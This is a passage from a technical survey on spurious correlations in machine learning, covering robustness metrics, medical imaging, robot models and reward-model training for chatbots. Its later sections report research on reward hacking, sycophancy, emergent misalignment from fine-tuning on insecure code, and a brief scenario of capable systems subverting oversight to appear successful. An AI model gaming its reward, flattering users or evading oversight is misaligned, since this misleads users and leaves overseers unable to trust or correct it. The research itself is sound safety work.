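On balanced data, a rule that uses only the nuisance is right 50% of the time on a two-way task. But a model that relies partly on the nuisance can still do well. Suppose one model is right on 95% of the usual pairings of label and nuisance and 75% of the rare ones, while another is right on 85% of both. Both score 85% on balanced data. The first model scores 93% when the usual pairings make up 90% of the data and 77% when they make up 10%, while the second scores 85% in both cases.

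Balanced accuracy is most informative when compared with accuracy on data like the training set. Reversing the pairing of label and nuisance makes the gap easier to see. If only the proportions change, however, it adds no information about accuracy, because the balanced score is halfway between the other two and the reversed score can be calculated from them. A score below 50% on reversed data is strong evidence of reliance on the nuisance. A smaller drop is ambiguous, because the rare pairings may be harder to classify, as when a white cow stands on snow. Testing a second model, trained on balanced data, on the same images helps to separate reliance from difficulty.

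Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the proportions of the groups in the test set, but it is noisy when the smallest group is small. The rarest group in one of Delzer and Bender's test sets had 165 images, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy, even if the model does equally well on every group. The average across groups is less noisy but can hide a drop in accuracy on one group. In one of their experiments, a correction raised the average from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

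### Editing the input

Equal accuracy in every group doesn't guarantee that individual predictions ignore the nuisance, because changing the nuisance can correct some predictions and make others wrong, leaving accuracy the same. Edited pairs avoid this problem because the analyst changes only the nuisance in each example and counts how many predictions change, as in the tests that swapped word endings in product reviews. The main difficulty is making an edit that changes nothing else.

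A model can also adapt to the editing method. Cooke and colleagues trained a diagnostic model on real chest X-rays and on X-rays to which their generator had added a single finding. This training largely corrected the model's shortcuts on edited images, although the model still predicted pneumonia too often after the generator added a lung mass. Because each edit added only one finding, the model also learned a new error, tending to underpredict other findings whenever one was present.

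An analyst who hasn't identified the nuisance can search for the smallest realistic edit that reverses a prediction. Delzer and Bender describe a smile detector that switched to "smiling" when a watermark became bolder, although the mouth stayed the same. An expert can then check whether each edit changed the correct label. The share that did, called feedback accuracy, rises as the model relies more on the right features.

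### When a representation contains the nuisance

Another check is to train a second model, called a probe, to predict the nuisance from the representation. This shows whether the information is present, but the original model may not use it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured both whether the information was present and whether the model used it. They trained networks with one code for the label and another for a recorded nuisance, on data where the label and nuisance were paired 95% of the time. One task was to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the nuisance. Another was to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance.

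The table shows the AUC with the pairing reversed, and how often a probe correctly predicted the nuisance from the label's code. The probe used balanced data, where guessing is right 50% of the time, because on data with a 95% pairing, a probe could predict the nuisance 95% of the time even from a code that contained only the correct label.

| Training method | Digits: AUC | Digits: thickness predicted | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: sex predicted |
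|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 80% | 0.46 | 85% |
| Balanced sampling | 0.97 | 84% | 0.84 | 67% |
| Balanced sampling and MMD | 0.97 | 98% | 0.77 | 60% |
| Balanced sampling and distance correlation | 0.98 | 52% | 0.85 | 54% |

On the digits, balanced sampling made stroke thickness slightly easier to predict from the code but greatly reduced the effect of thickness on the classifier. With the MMD penalty, the probe recovered thickness almost perfectly, yet the AUC was still 0.97. The penalty didn't enforce independence between the two codes because it compared their distributions, which can match even if one code is a copy of the other.

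A representation can contain a nuisance without harm because the final layer uses only some directions in it. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for shape and one for background, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe can recover the background perfectly, but changing the background does not change the prediction.

To tell whether the prediction uses the nuisance, an analyst can compute a sensitivity that Delzer and Bender describe:

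S = (gradient of the model's score with respect to r) · v.

The vector v can be the average representation of examples with the nuisance minus the average of those without it, using only examples with the same label. Mixing labels would add differences between cows and penguins to v. If v is (0, 2), weights of (1, 0) give a sensitivity S of 0, while weights of (1, 0.5) give 1. With a linear final layer, S is exactly the average difference in score between examples with and without the nuisance. S can miss effects that cancel across examples, so edited inputs remain the more direct test.

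A probe is still useful if someone plans to retrain the final layer, because new data with a spurious correlation could teach that layer to use the nuisance. A probe's failure to recover the nuisance is weaker evidence than a success, since a more flexible probe might recover it.

### Nuisance orthogonality in robot models

Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, tested whether keeping the nuisance in separate directions predicts robustness. World action models control robots using a pretrained image or video generator. The authors measured each generator's representation, h, before training it to control a robot. For an image x and a version T(x) with different lighting, background, camera angle or sensor noise, the displacement and its nuisance orthogonality are

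d = h(T(x)) − h(x),

orthogonality = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²,

where P projects d onto the directions in which unaltered scenes differ from one another. If scenes differ only in the first of two coordinates and new lighting moves the representation by (3, 4), the score is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. A high score means that the altered lighting mostly doesn't resemble a change of scene. The authors used 40 unaltered scenes and 1,200 altered images.

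Across nine generators, the average orthogonality score had a correlation of about 0.91 with the average success rate of the resulting robot models on simulated tasks under the same kinds of change. The lowest-scoring generator, Wan2.2, had an orthogonality of 0.594 and a success rate of 46.5%, while the highest, FLUX.2, had 0.799 and 89.0%. Without Wan2.2, the overall correlation drops to about 0.79. The correlation for lighting alone is only about 0.48.

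Orthogonality is therefore a promising way to compare generators before compute-intensive training, but a comparison of nine models can't establish that it causes robustness, especially since the models also differ in architecture and pretraining. A version of FLUX.2 without its pretrained weights scored 0.724, well above another generator's 0.645, but both had a success rate of about 64%. The number of features may also affect the score, because forty scenes span at most 39 directions, so a random displacement among 3,000 features would score about 0.99.

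Robot training didn't erase the nuisance even in the best model, FLUX.2. In a test with different camera angles, training increased FLUX.2's variance between normal scenes 13.4-fold, while the displacement caused by the camera grew less than threefold. In Wan2.2, the variance between scenes grew 4.4-fold, but the displacement along the directions that distinguish scenes grew 5.6-fold. Training evidently made the nuisance in FLUX.2 smaller relative to the information needed for the task.

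### Choosing a model without nuisance labels

Choosing the training length or penalty strength is also a test, because the analyst keeps whichever model scores best on the validation data. If those data contain the training correlation, this selection favours models that rely on the nuisance. In the animal collection, the background rule would score 90% and be chosen over a model that used shape and scored 85%.

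Researchers often avoid this by recording the nuisance in the validation data, even for methods that don't need it during training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to select the final model for every method it compared. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites earlier evidence that selecting by average accuracy instead can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Selecting by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, and by 0.3 to 11 points for the margin-control losses across three datasets.

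*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports a much smaller drop on Waterbirds, from 90.9% to 89.3%, when its method used no group labels for training or selection. However, the Waterbirds validation set splits each type of bird evenly between backgrounds, so average accuracy already penalises reliance on the background. The paper limits its conclusion to cases where the validation data resemble the test data, and an analyst with only biased data would not have such a validation set.

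Without recorded nuisances, an analyst can select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst label, as *Change is Hard* does. This penalises models that do badly on rare labels, but it may not detect dependence on the nuisance. The rule that classifies by background is 90% accurate on both cows and penguins, so it would score well.

Some methods instead estimate accuracy on new data without labels, often from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that such methods fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations. It also tested five of them on groups without such correlations, where the estimates ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A likely reason for the failures is that a model that relies on the background can be confidently wrong about a cow on snow.

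Recording the nuisance doesn't help much if the validation set contains too few rare examples. If there are four, and a model gets each right with probability one half, it has a 6% chance of getting all four right. Among 50 such models with independent errors, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A long search over settings can therefore find a model that looks robust by luck.

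### A reproducibility study with scarce data

Delzer and Bender designed their 2026 study around this problem. They built eight datasets, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each rare combination had only eight training and two validation images. The nuisances were the background brightness of synthetic squares, a watermark on smiling faces, gender in a hair-colour task and the hospital that supplied the tissue. A ninth dataset had a natural correlation between the size and maturity of ovarian follicles.

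The study applied five corrections to the same biased network for each dataset. Two of them, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the nuisance direction v from recorded values. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead generates images that reverse the model's prediction and asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the image joins the training data with its original label. Averaged over the nine datasets, the test accuracies were:

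| Correction | What it does | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Balances the groups | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Emphasises groups with high loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the nuisance direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

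CFKD had the highest group average on six of the nine datasets, which supports its designers' claim that it can correct strong biases. It doesn't require the nuisance variable to be recorded, but its teacher here was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. On one of the tissue datasets, CFKD left the average unchanged at 75.4% and lowered the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. The cause was not determined.

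An earlier finding that RR-ClArC usually outperforms P-ClArC held on eight of the nine datasets with recorded nuisance values, but on only two of the five where the automated method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, produced usable values. That method had previously succeeded with a watermark, but here only 20% of the images it assigned to the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged there. Most of the usable results still required people to inspect and mark the clusters by hand.

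On average, last-layer retraining did not match Group DRO, although it had on larger datasets. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because the last layer was retrained on training images that the network had usually already fitted perfectly, rather than on held-out images. On the follicles, with 93 images per group, it did better than Group DRO (82.7% against 79.2%).

Choosing models by validation score was often unreliable. On the follicles, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test set, while changing one setting would have given 81.1%. The study used one network architecture and corrected one nuisance at a time, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. It gives stronger evidence that methods can behave very differently when few of the rare examples are available.

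### From constructed shifts to natural ones

Constructed tests can exaggerate the value of a correction if their correlations are stronger than real ones. On the digits, Müller and Berens found no substantial gains with pairings of up to 85%, but the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30 with a 98% pairing. On X-rays, several methods also helped at weaker pairings. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), methods designed for new environments significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the added correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without that correlation.

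*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites earlier evidence that robustness to synthetic shifts doesn't guarantee robustness to natural ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still lose substantial accuracy on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets.

A natural distribution shift may not change the relationship between the nuisance and the label. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the test images in one WILDS satellite dataset come from later years and do not reverse the correlations in the training data. A model could do well on them while still relying on a nuisance.

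*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is widespread. In most leading benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on data like the training set also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. If the shift reversed an important spurious correlation, models that relied on it more would do better on data like the training set and worse on the shifted data. A strong positive relationship between the two accuracies therefore suggests that the benchmark is unsuitable for testing whether a method removes such reliance, and helps to explain why ordinary training often does best on these benchmarks.

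An average over the shifted data can also hide subsets where the model with the higher average does worse. Suppose one model is 80% accurate on every part of a test set, and another is 95% accurate on three fifths of it and 60% accurate on the rest. The second model has the higher average, 81%, but does much worse on two fifths of the examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for such subsets. They found coherent ones, some containing more than half of the shifted data, where models that did better on data like the training set did worse. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from this work, in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or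 an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

Hospital data provide some of the clearest evidence that models still depend on naturally occurring nuisances. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large pretrained networks for tissue images. All of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, since centres differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Errors in classifying cancer type were also linked to images of other classes from the same centre, which is evidence that the centre affected predictions too. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 networks found none fully robust. Standardising the stains and correcting the representations for differences between centres didn't eliminate the drops in performance.

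*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. The benchmark measures whether images with similar representations tend to share a biological class or a centre. Like a probe, it tests the representation, so a model with a good score would still need to have its predictions checked at new centres.

In tests on chest X-rays, the choice of metric also affects how serious a failure looks. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with strong results on their own datasets did consistently poorly on others. The AUC fell less than metrics that depend on the decision threshold or on how common a disease is. Some models detected over 90% of cases but also flagged nearly all the healthy patients. This can be hidden in the AUC, which depends only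 on how a model ranks patients. Some of the sharper falls in the other metrics, though, could be due to differences in how common each disease is.

An external test set can also be too small or too selectively chosen to support a conclusion. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared performance on X-rays from two sources, but the external set contained only 79 images, including three of infarction and one of osteopenia. The organisers searched reports for suitable cases and asked radiologists to confirm them. They describe the comparison as exploratory and warn against treating it as evidence that models now generalise across centres.

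### Reading a results table

The X-ray experiment by Müller and Berens shows how a table can give a false impression of robustness. In the training data, 95% of the patients with fluid around the lungs were men and 95% of those without it were women. Suppose a paper gave only these AUCs, where adversarial training penalises the network if a second network can predict the patient's sex:

| Training method | Original test set | Sex and diagnosis independent |
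|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both models relied heavily on sex, or on features associated with it. Their AUCs fall to 0.46 and 0.64 when the relationship between sex and diagnosis is the reverse of that in training, although neither model performs worse when sex stops predicting the diagnosis. Adversarial training appears to improve performance.

The two columns are so similar partly because the correlation was strengthened only in the training data. The original test set kept its own proportions, in which sex and diagnosis were probably only weakly linked, so it did not measure performance on data like the training set.

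The AUC also hides a model's reliance on sex because it averages over pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without. When sex and diagnosis are independent and both sexes are equally common, relying on sex helps in the quarter of pairs where a man has the condition and a woman doesn't, and hurts in the quarter where the reverse is true. These effects partly cancel out. In the reversed data, relying on sex hurts in about 90% of pairs (0.95²).

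Balanced sampling did much better, with AUCs of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84 on the original, independent and reversed data. Adding the distance-correlation penalty gave 0.88, 0.88 and 0.85. The penalty made sex harder to predict from the representation, but the 0.01 difference on reversed data is much smaller than the variation between training runs, so it isn't evidence of better predictions. All the X-rays came from the same collection, so either model could still depend on a scanner or hospital marking that would differ in other collections.

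## Nuisances in reward models and language-model fine-tuning

Nuisances can also mislead the models that developers use to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. An AI model can make the comparisons instead. The language model then generates new answers, and training adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

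In reward-model training, the input is a prompt with two answers, and the label indicates which answer is better. Possible nuisances include length, formatting and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the truth. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy together as shortcuts that reward models exploit.

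Most reward models give each answer a score, s, and convert the difference between two scores into a probability:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

Training a reward model raises the probability it assigns to the recorded preferences. If the preferred answers are usually longer, the model can fit many of these preferences by giving longer answers higher scores.

### Why optimisation enlarges a small dependence

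Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give the usual objective for the language model as

average score − β · KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where the second term penalises moving away from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(s/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

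Suppose two answers are equally good and the original model gives each half the time, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 higher. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the longer answer 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.02, a value Lamparth and colleagues used, the optimal fine-tuned model gives the longer answer 99.3% of the time, because exp(0.1/0.02) is about 148. A dependence on length that barely affects predicted preferences can therefore determine what the language model writes.

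Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the answers, and a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not predict it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary reward model with InfoRM, which uses an information bottleneck. On new maths datasets, the ordinary model chose the better answer 83.0% of the time and InfoRM 82.5%. But a language model trained with the ordinary reward model solved 83.1% of the problems, while one trained with InfoRM solved 49.9%, compared with 80.0% before this training. With InfoRM, the predicted reward diverged sharply from the actual accuracy as training went on.

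### When length is part of quality

Length can affect how good an answer is, whereas the background of a photograph has no bearing on which animal is in it. A proof, for example, needs its intermediate steps, and these make it longer. The association between length and preference is therefore not purely spurious, and a reward model that ignored everything length affects would also ignore missing steps. Nor do reward models always give longer answers higher scores. Yang and colleagues found that existing models tended to give longer maths answers lower scores.

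Lamparth and colleagues tested a simple correction, subtracting up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, four times at each penalty strength. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

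They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one nuisance pushes the language model towards another. The rise in confidence supports this explanation, but accuracy could also have fallen partly because the shorter answers left out useful content.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

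### Training on ties

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It implicitly scores an answer as a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show that DPO can learn to rely on a nuisance, even with unlimited data, if the nuisance predicts the preferred answer directly or correlates with features that do. They propose adding ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the nuisance.

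A coin flip decides which answer in a tie counts as the winner. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, the average loss over both outcomes is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

This loss is lowest when m is zero, so training on ties teaches the model to score both answers equally. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore choose which ties to use:

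1. Train a model on the ordinary comparisons.
2. Take the preferred answer from some of these comparisons and change only the nuisance, so that the original and altered answers form a tie.
3. Compute m for each tie and keep the ties where it is furthest from zero.
4. Train a new model on the ordinary comparisons and the selected ties.

For models whose scores are linear in the features, they prove that this selection is the best on average among rules that use only m. The proof assumes that the nuisance differences follow a suitable normal distribution and that the ties have little total weight. The expected benefit of a tie is then proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a tie with m = 2 helps about 12 times as much as one with m = 0.5.

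They first tested this on synthetic data in which each answer has ten quality features and ten nuisance features. The nuisance features depend on

g = a · quality + √(1 − a²) · noise.

In training, a is 1, so the nuisance features rise with quality. Setting a to −1 reverses this relationship and setting it to 0 removes it, without changing the overall distribution of the nuisance features. A second parameter controls the correlation between the random errors in the two sets of features in the same way. Adding 100 selected ties raised accuracy on data without either correlation from 71.0% to 80.2%. Reaching the same accuracy with randomly selected ties took about 300.

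They then used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B on two text tasks. In the first, the model chooses between hotels whose quality depends on price, distance, star rating and a random term. Seven irrelevant details, such as building age and lobby size, usually look better for the better hotel. A tie gives one hotel the irrelevant details of another. In the second, the model should choose the safe answer to a request, but the safe answer contains more of a certain emoji in about 97.5% of training pairs. A tie compares the safe answer with a copy without emojis.

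Each model trained on 5,000 comparisons plus the ties. The table shows accuracy when the correlation was reversed or absent:

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, absent | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest differences | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

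Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5% with the correlation reversed and 73.4% with it absent. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy was 97.9% on data like the training set and 95.3% on reversed data, so the model now depended little on the irrelevant details. On the emoji task, the corresponding figures were 92.6% and 75.5%, so the model still relied on emojis. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, also benefited from selection, but this was tested in only one run.

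Accuracy alone could have been a misleading measure of whether a model had learned to ignore irrelevant details. When Moya and colleagues added ties to an already trained hotel model instead of training from scratch, accuracy without the correlation rose to 86.9%. But the average squared difference between tied answers also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8, so the model had not become less sensitive to those details.

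Tie training requires the analyst to name the nuisance and change it without affecting quality. This is easy with emojis, but shortening an answer may remove something useful. Ties also depend on someone's judgement that two answers are equally good. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* acknowledges that the method can't take a model beyond the best available judgement of quality.

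*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead relies on knowing which attributes make an answer good. It generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of these attributes, and creates ties by pairing two answers with an unrelated question, so that bullet points earn no reward unless the content is relevant. Like a semantic corruption, the unrelated question removes what should matter and keeps the formatting. An earlier method, RRM, also made ties from answers to other prompts. Moya and colleagues point out that their own theory doesn't cover such ties, because the two answers usually differ in more than the nuisance.

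### Invariance penalties and separate codes

Wang and colleagues apply counterfactual invariance to reward models, using marginal and conditional MMD penalties on the scores. They group answers by the value of the nuisance, for example by range of length. The conditional version treats preferred and rejected answers separately. Both versions need the value of the nuisance for every answer.

In their sycophancy test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." began the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained language models against each reward model and generated 50 answers to each test prompt. The phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

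Their causal graph implies the marginal condition, but the conditional penalty worked better, probably because they added the phrase according to which answer was preferred. The label therefore came before the nuisance, as in other problems that suit a conditional penalty. The user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the test measures overuse of a phrase rather than agreement with false claims.

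Neither the conditional nor the marginal penalty was consistently better. In a film-review task, the conditional penalty reduced average accuracy from 74% to 58% on reviews that mentioned the nuisance concept, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88%.

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, doesn't require anyone to name the nuisance. It applies the two-code approach to a language model's representation of an answer. It computes the score from the main code, and training removes information about preferences from the other code.

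They tested it by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both. The ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on unaltered data. The drop was 4.0 points for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. On the new maths datasets, language models trained with CausalRM solved 89.6% of problems, compared with 88.5% for the best alternative.

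These results are better than the design alone would suggest. Training pushes anything that predicts preferences into the main code, as in other two-code methods, and the stock phrase predicted preferences well. InfoRM has no second code but avoided about three quarters of the loss that CausalRM avoided, so compression may explain much of the benefit. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also added a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset. An ordinary reward model generally had the lowest accuracy even on natural examples, especially when much of the data contained the phrase.

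### Spurious correlations from fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that how this dataset is assembled can introduce a nuisance. Their main example is insecure code that another model wrote when told to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would. Every training example therefore combines the task with a malicious persona. A model fine-tuned on this code can give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In earlier experiments, Betley and colleagues did not find this misalignment when the same kind of code appeared in an educational context.

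Their method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest pattern in the change. This pattern is u·vᵀ, where u and v are the leading singular vectors, two lists of numbers of length 1.
3. Discard this model and fine-tune the original again. At each step, remove the pattern from the gradient g by replacing it with g − (uᵀgv)·uvᵀ.

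If u and v both pick out the first coordinate, the last step sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero. This leaves the original weights unchanged in that direction. Earlier methods instead remove the direction from the model's activations, which can also destroy information the task needs.

GRASP needs no labels for the nuisance, but it assumes that the nuisance pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the task spreads its effect over many directions, and that the nuisance has a much larger consistent effect than the task. If the nuisance's consistent effect is four times the task's and the task covers 25 directions equally, the product of the two alignments between the true and estimated vectors is at least 1 − 2/(4 × √25) = 0.9, ignoring sampling noise, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

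The last assumption relies on the original model predicting the nuisance poorly, since poorly predicted data cause larger changes. GRASP could therefore miss a link that the original model already predicts, such as one between length and quality. The assumption supplies knowledge that inputs and labels alone can't provide.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.0% of the time, excluding incoherent answers. GRASP reduced this to zero, while the share of vulnerable code, which measures task performance, fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. The best earlier method for reducing misalignment, which used labels, left 0.5% of answers misaligned and produced vulnerable code 84.8% of the time. With 800 answers, 0.5% is at most four, so GRASP's advantage over this method is clearer in task performance.

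The other two tasks used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One dataset contained bad medical advice, and the other contained financial advice from Reddit, and 70% of its documents leaned politically right. Task scores in the table run from 0 to 5. For medicine, they measure how closely the model followed the instructions behind the bad advice.

| Method | Medical: misaligned | Medical: task score | Finance: right-leaning | Finance: task score |
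|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Removal from activity during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Removal from activity during use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

The original model's figure was 33.6%, so GRASP removed more than half of the political shift. But the original model scored 1.69 on the financial task, so every form of fine-tuning made its advice worse by this measure. On the medical data, removing the direction from the model's activity during training gave a higher task score than GRASP but left more misalignment.

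These comparisons rely heavily on AI judges. GPT-4o classified the political lean of the Reddit documents and later judged the lean and financial content of the answers. It also generated the medical dataset and judged how well answers followed the same instructions. Its errors could affect both the training data and the evaluation.

### When the trained model produces the data

Methods based on the nuisance-varying family assume that only the relationship between nuisance and label changes. The hotel test satisfies this assumption by design, because quality, labels and relevant details are the same in every version. The assumption is much less plausible when a language model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.

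To see why, let y be whether an answer is good, z its length and x its text. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s(x)/β), so the distribution of texts with a given quality and length becomes proportional to

p(x | y, z) · exp(s(x)/β).

Fine-tuning leaves the distribution of answers with a given quality and length unchanged only if the reward model scores all such answers equally. If it also rewards confident wording, good long answers will become more confident. The share of good answers, p(y), should also change, because training aims to increase it. The family holds both distributions fixed.

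Optimisation can also move the nuisance into a range where the reward model had little data. Suppose answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the score rises by 0.001 per token. With β = 0.02, the average length would increase by 0.001 × 50² / 0.02 = 125 tokens. Fewer than 1% of the original answers would be at least as long as the new average.

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a more serious version of this problem. During training, behaving well is usually the best way to appear successful. A more capable system might gain new, harmful ways to appear successful, such as subverting oversight. Reversing a correlation among the original answers would not test for this behaviour, because it never appeared in them.

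Lamparth and colleagues prove that fixed evaluation data can't be used to tell whether a correction worked. They construct four cases with different original language models but the same reward model, correction, evaluation data and true quality scores, so any score computed from the evaluation data is identical in all four. After optimisation, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, it succeeds but increases another nuisance. In the third, it replaces one nuisance with another without improving quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without affecting other nuisances.

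They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers in one dataset, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Comparisons within a prompt matter more for optimisation, because it selects among possible answers to the same prompt.

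One paper surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one nuisance without increasing another. It recommends optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward model, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of their new answers. Even this test can only rule out changes in the features it measures.
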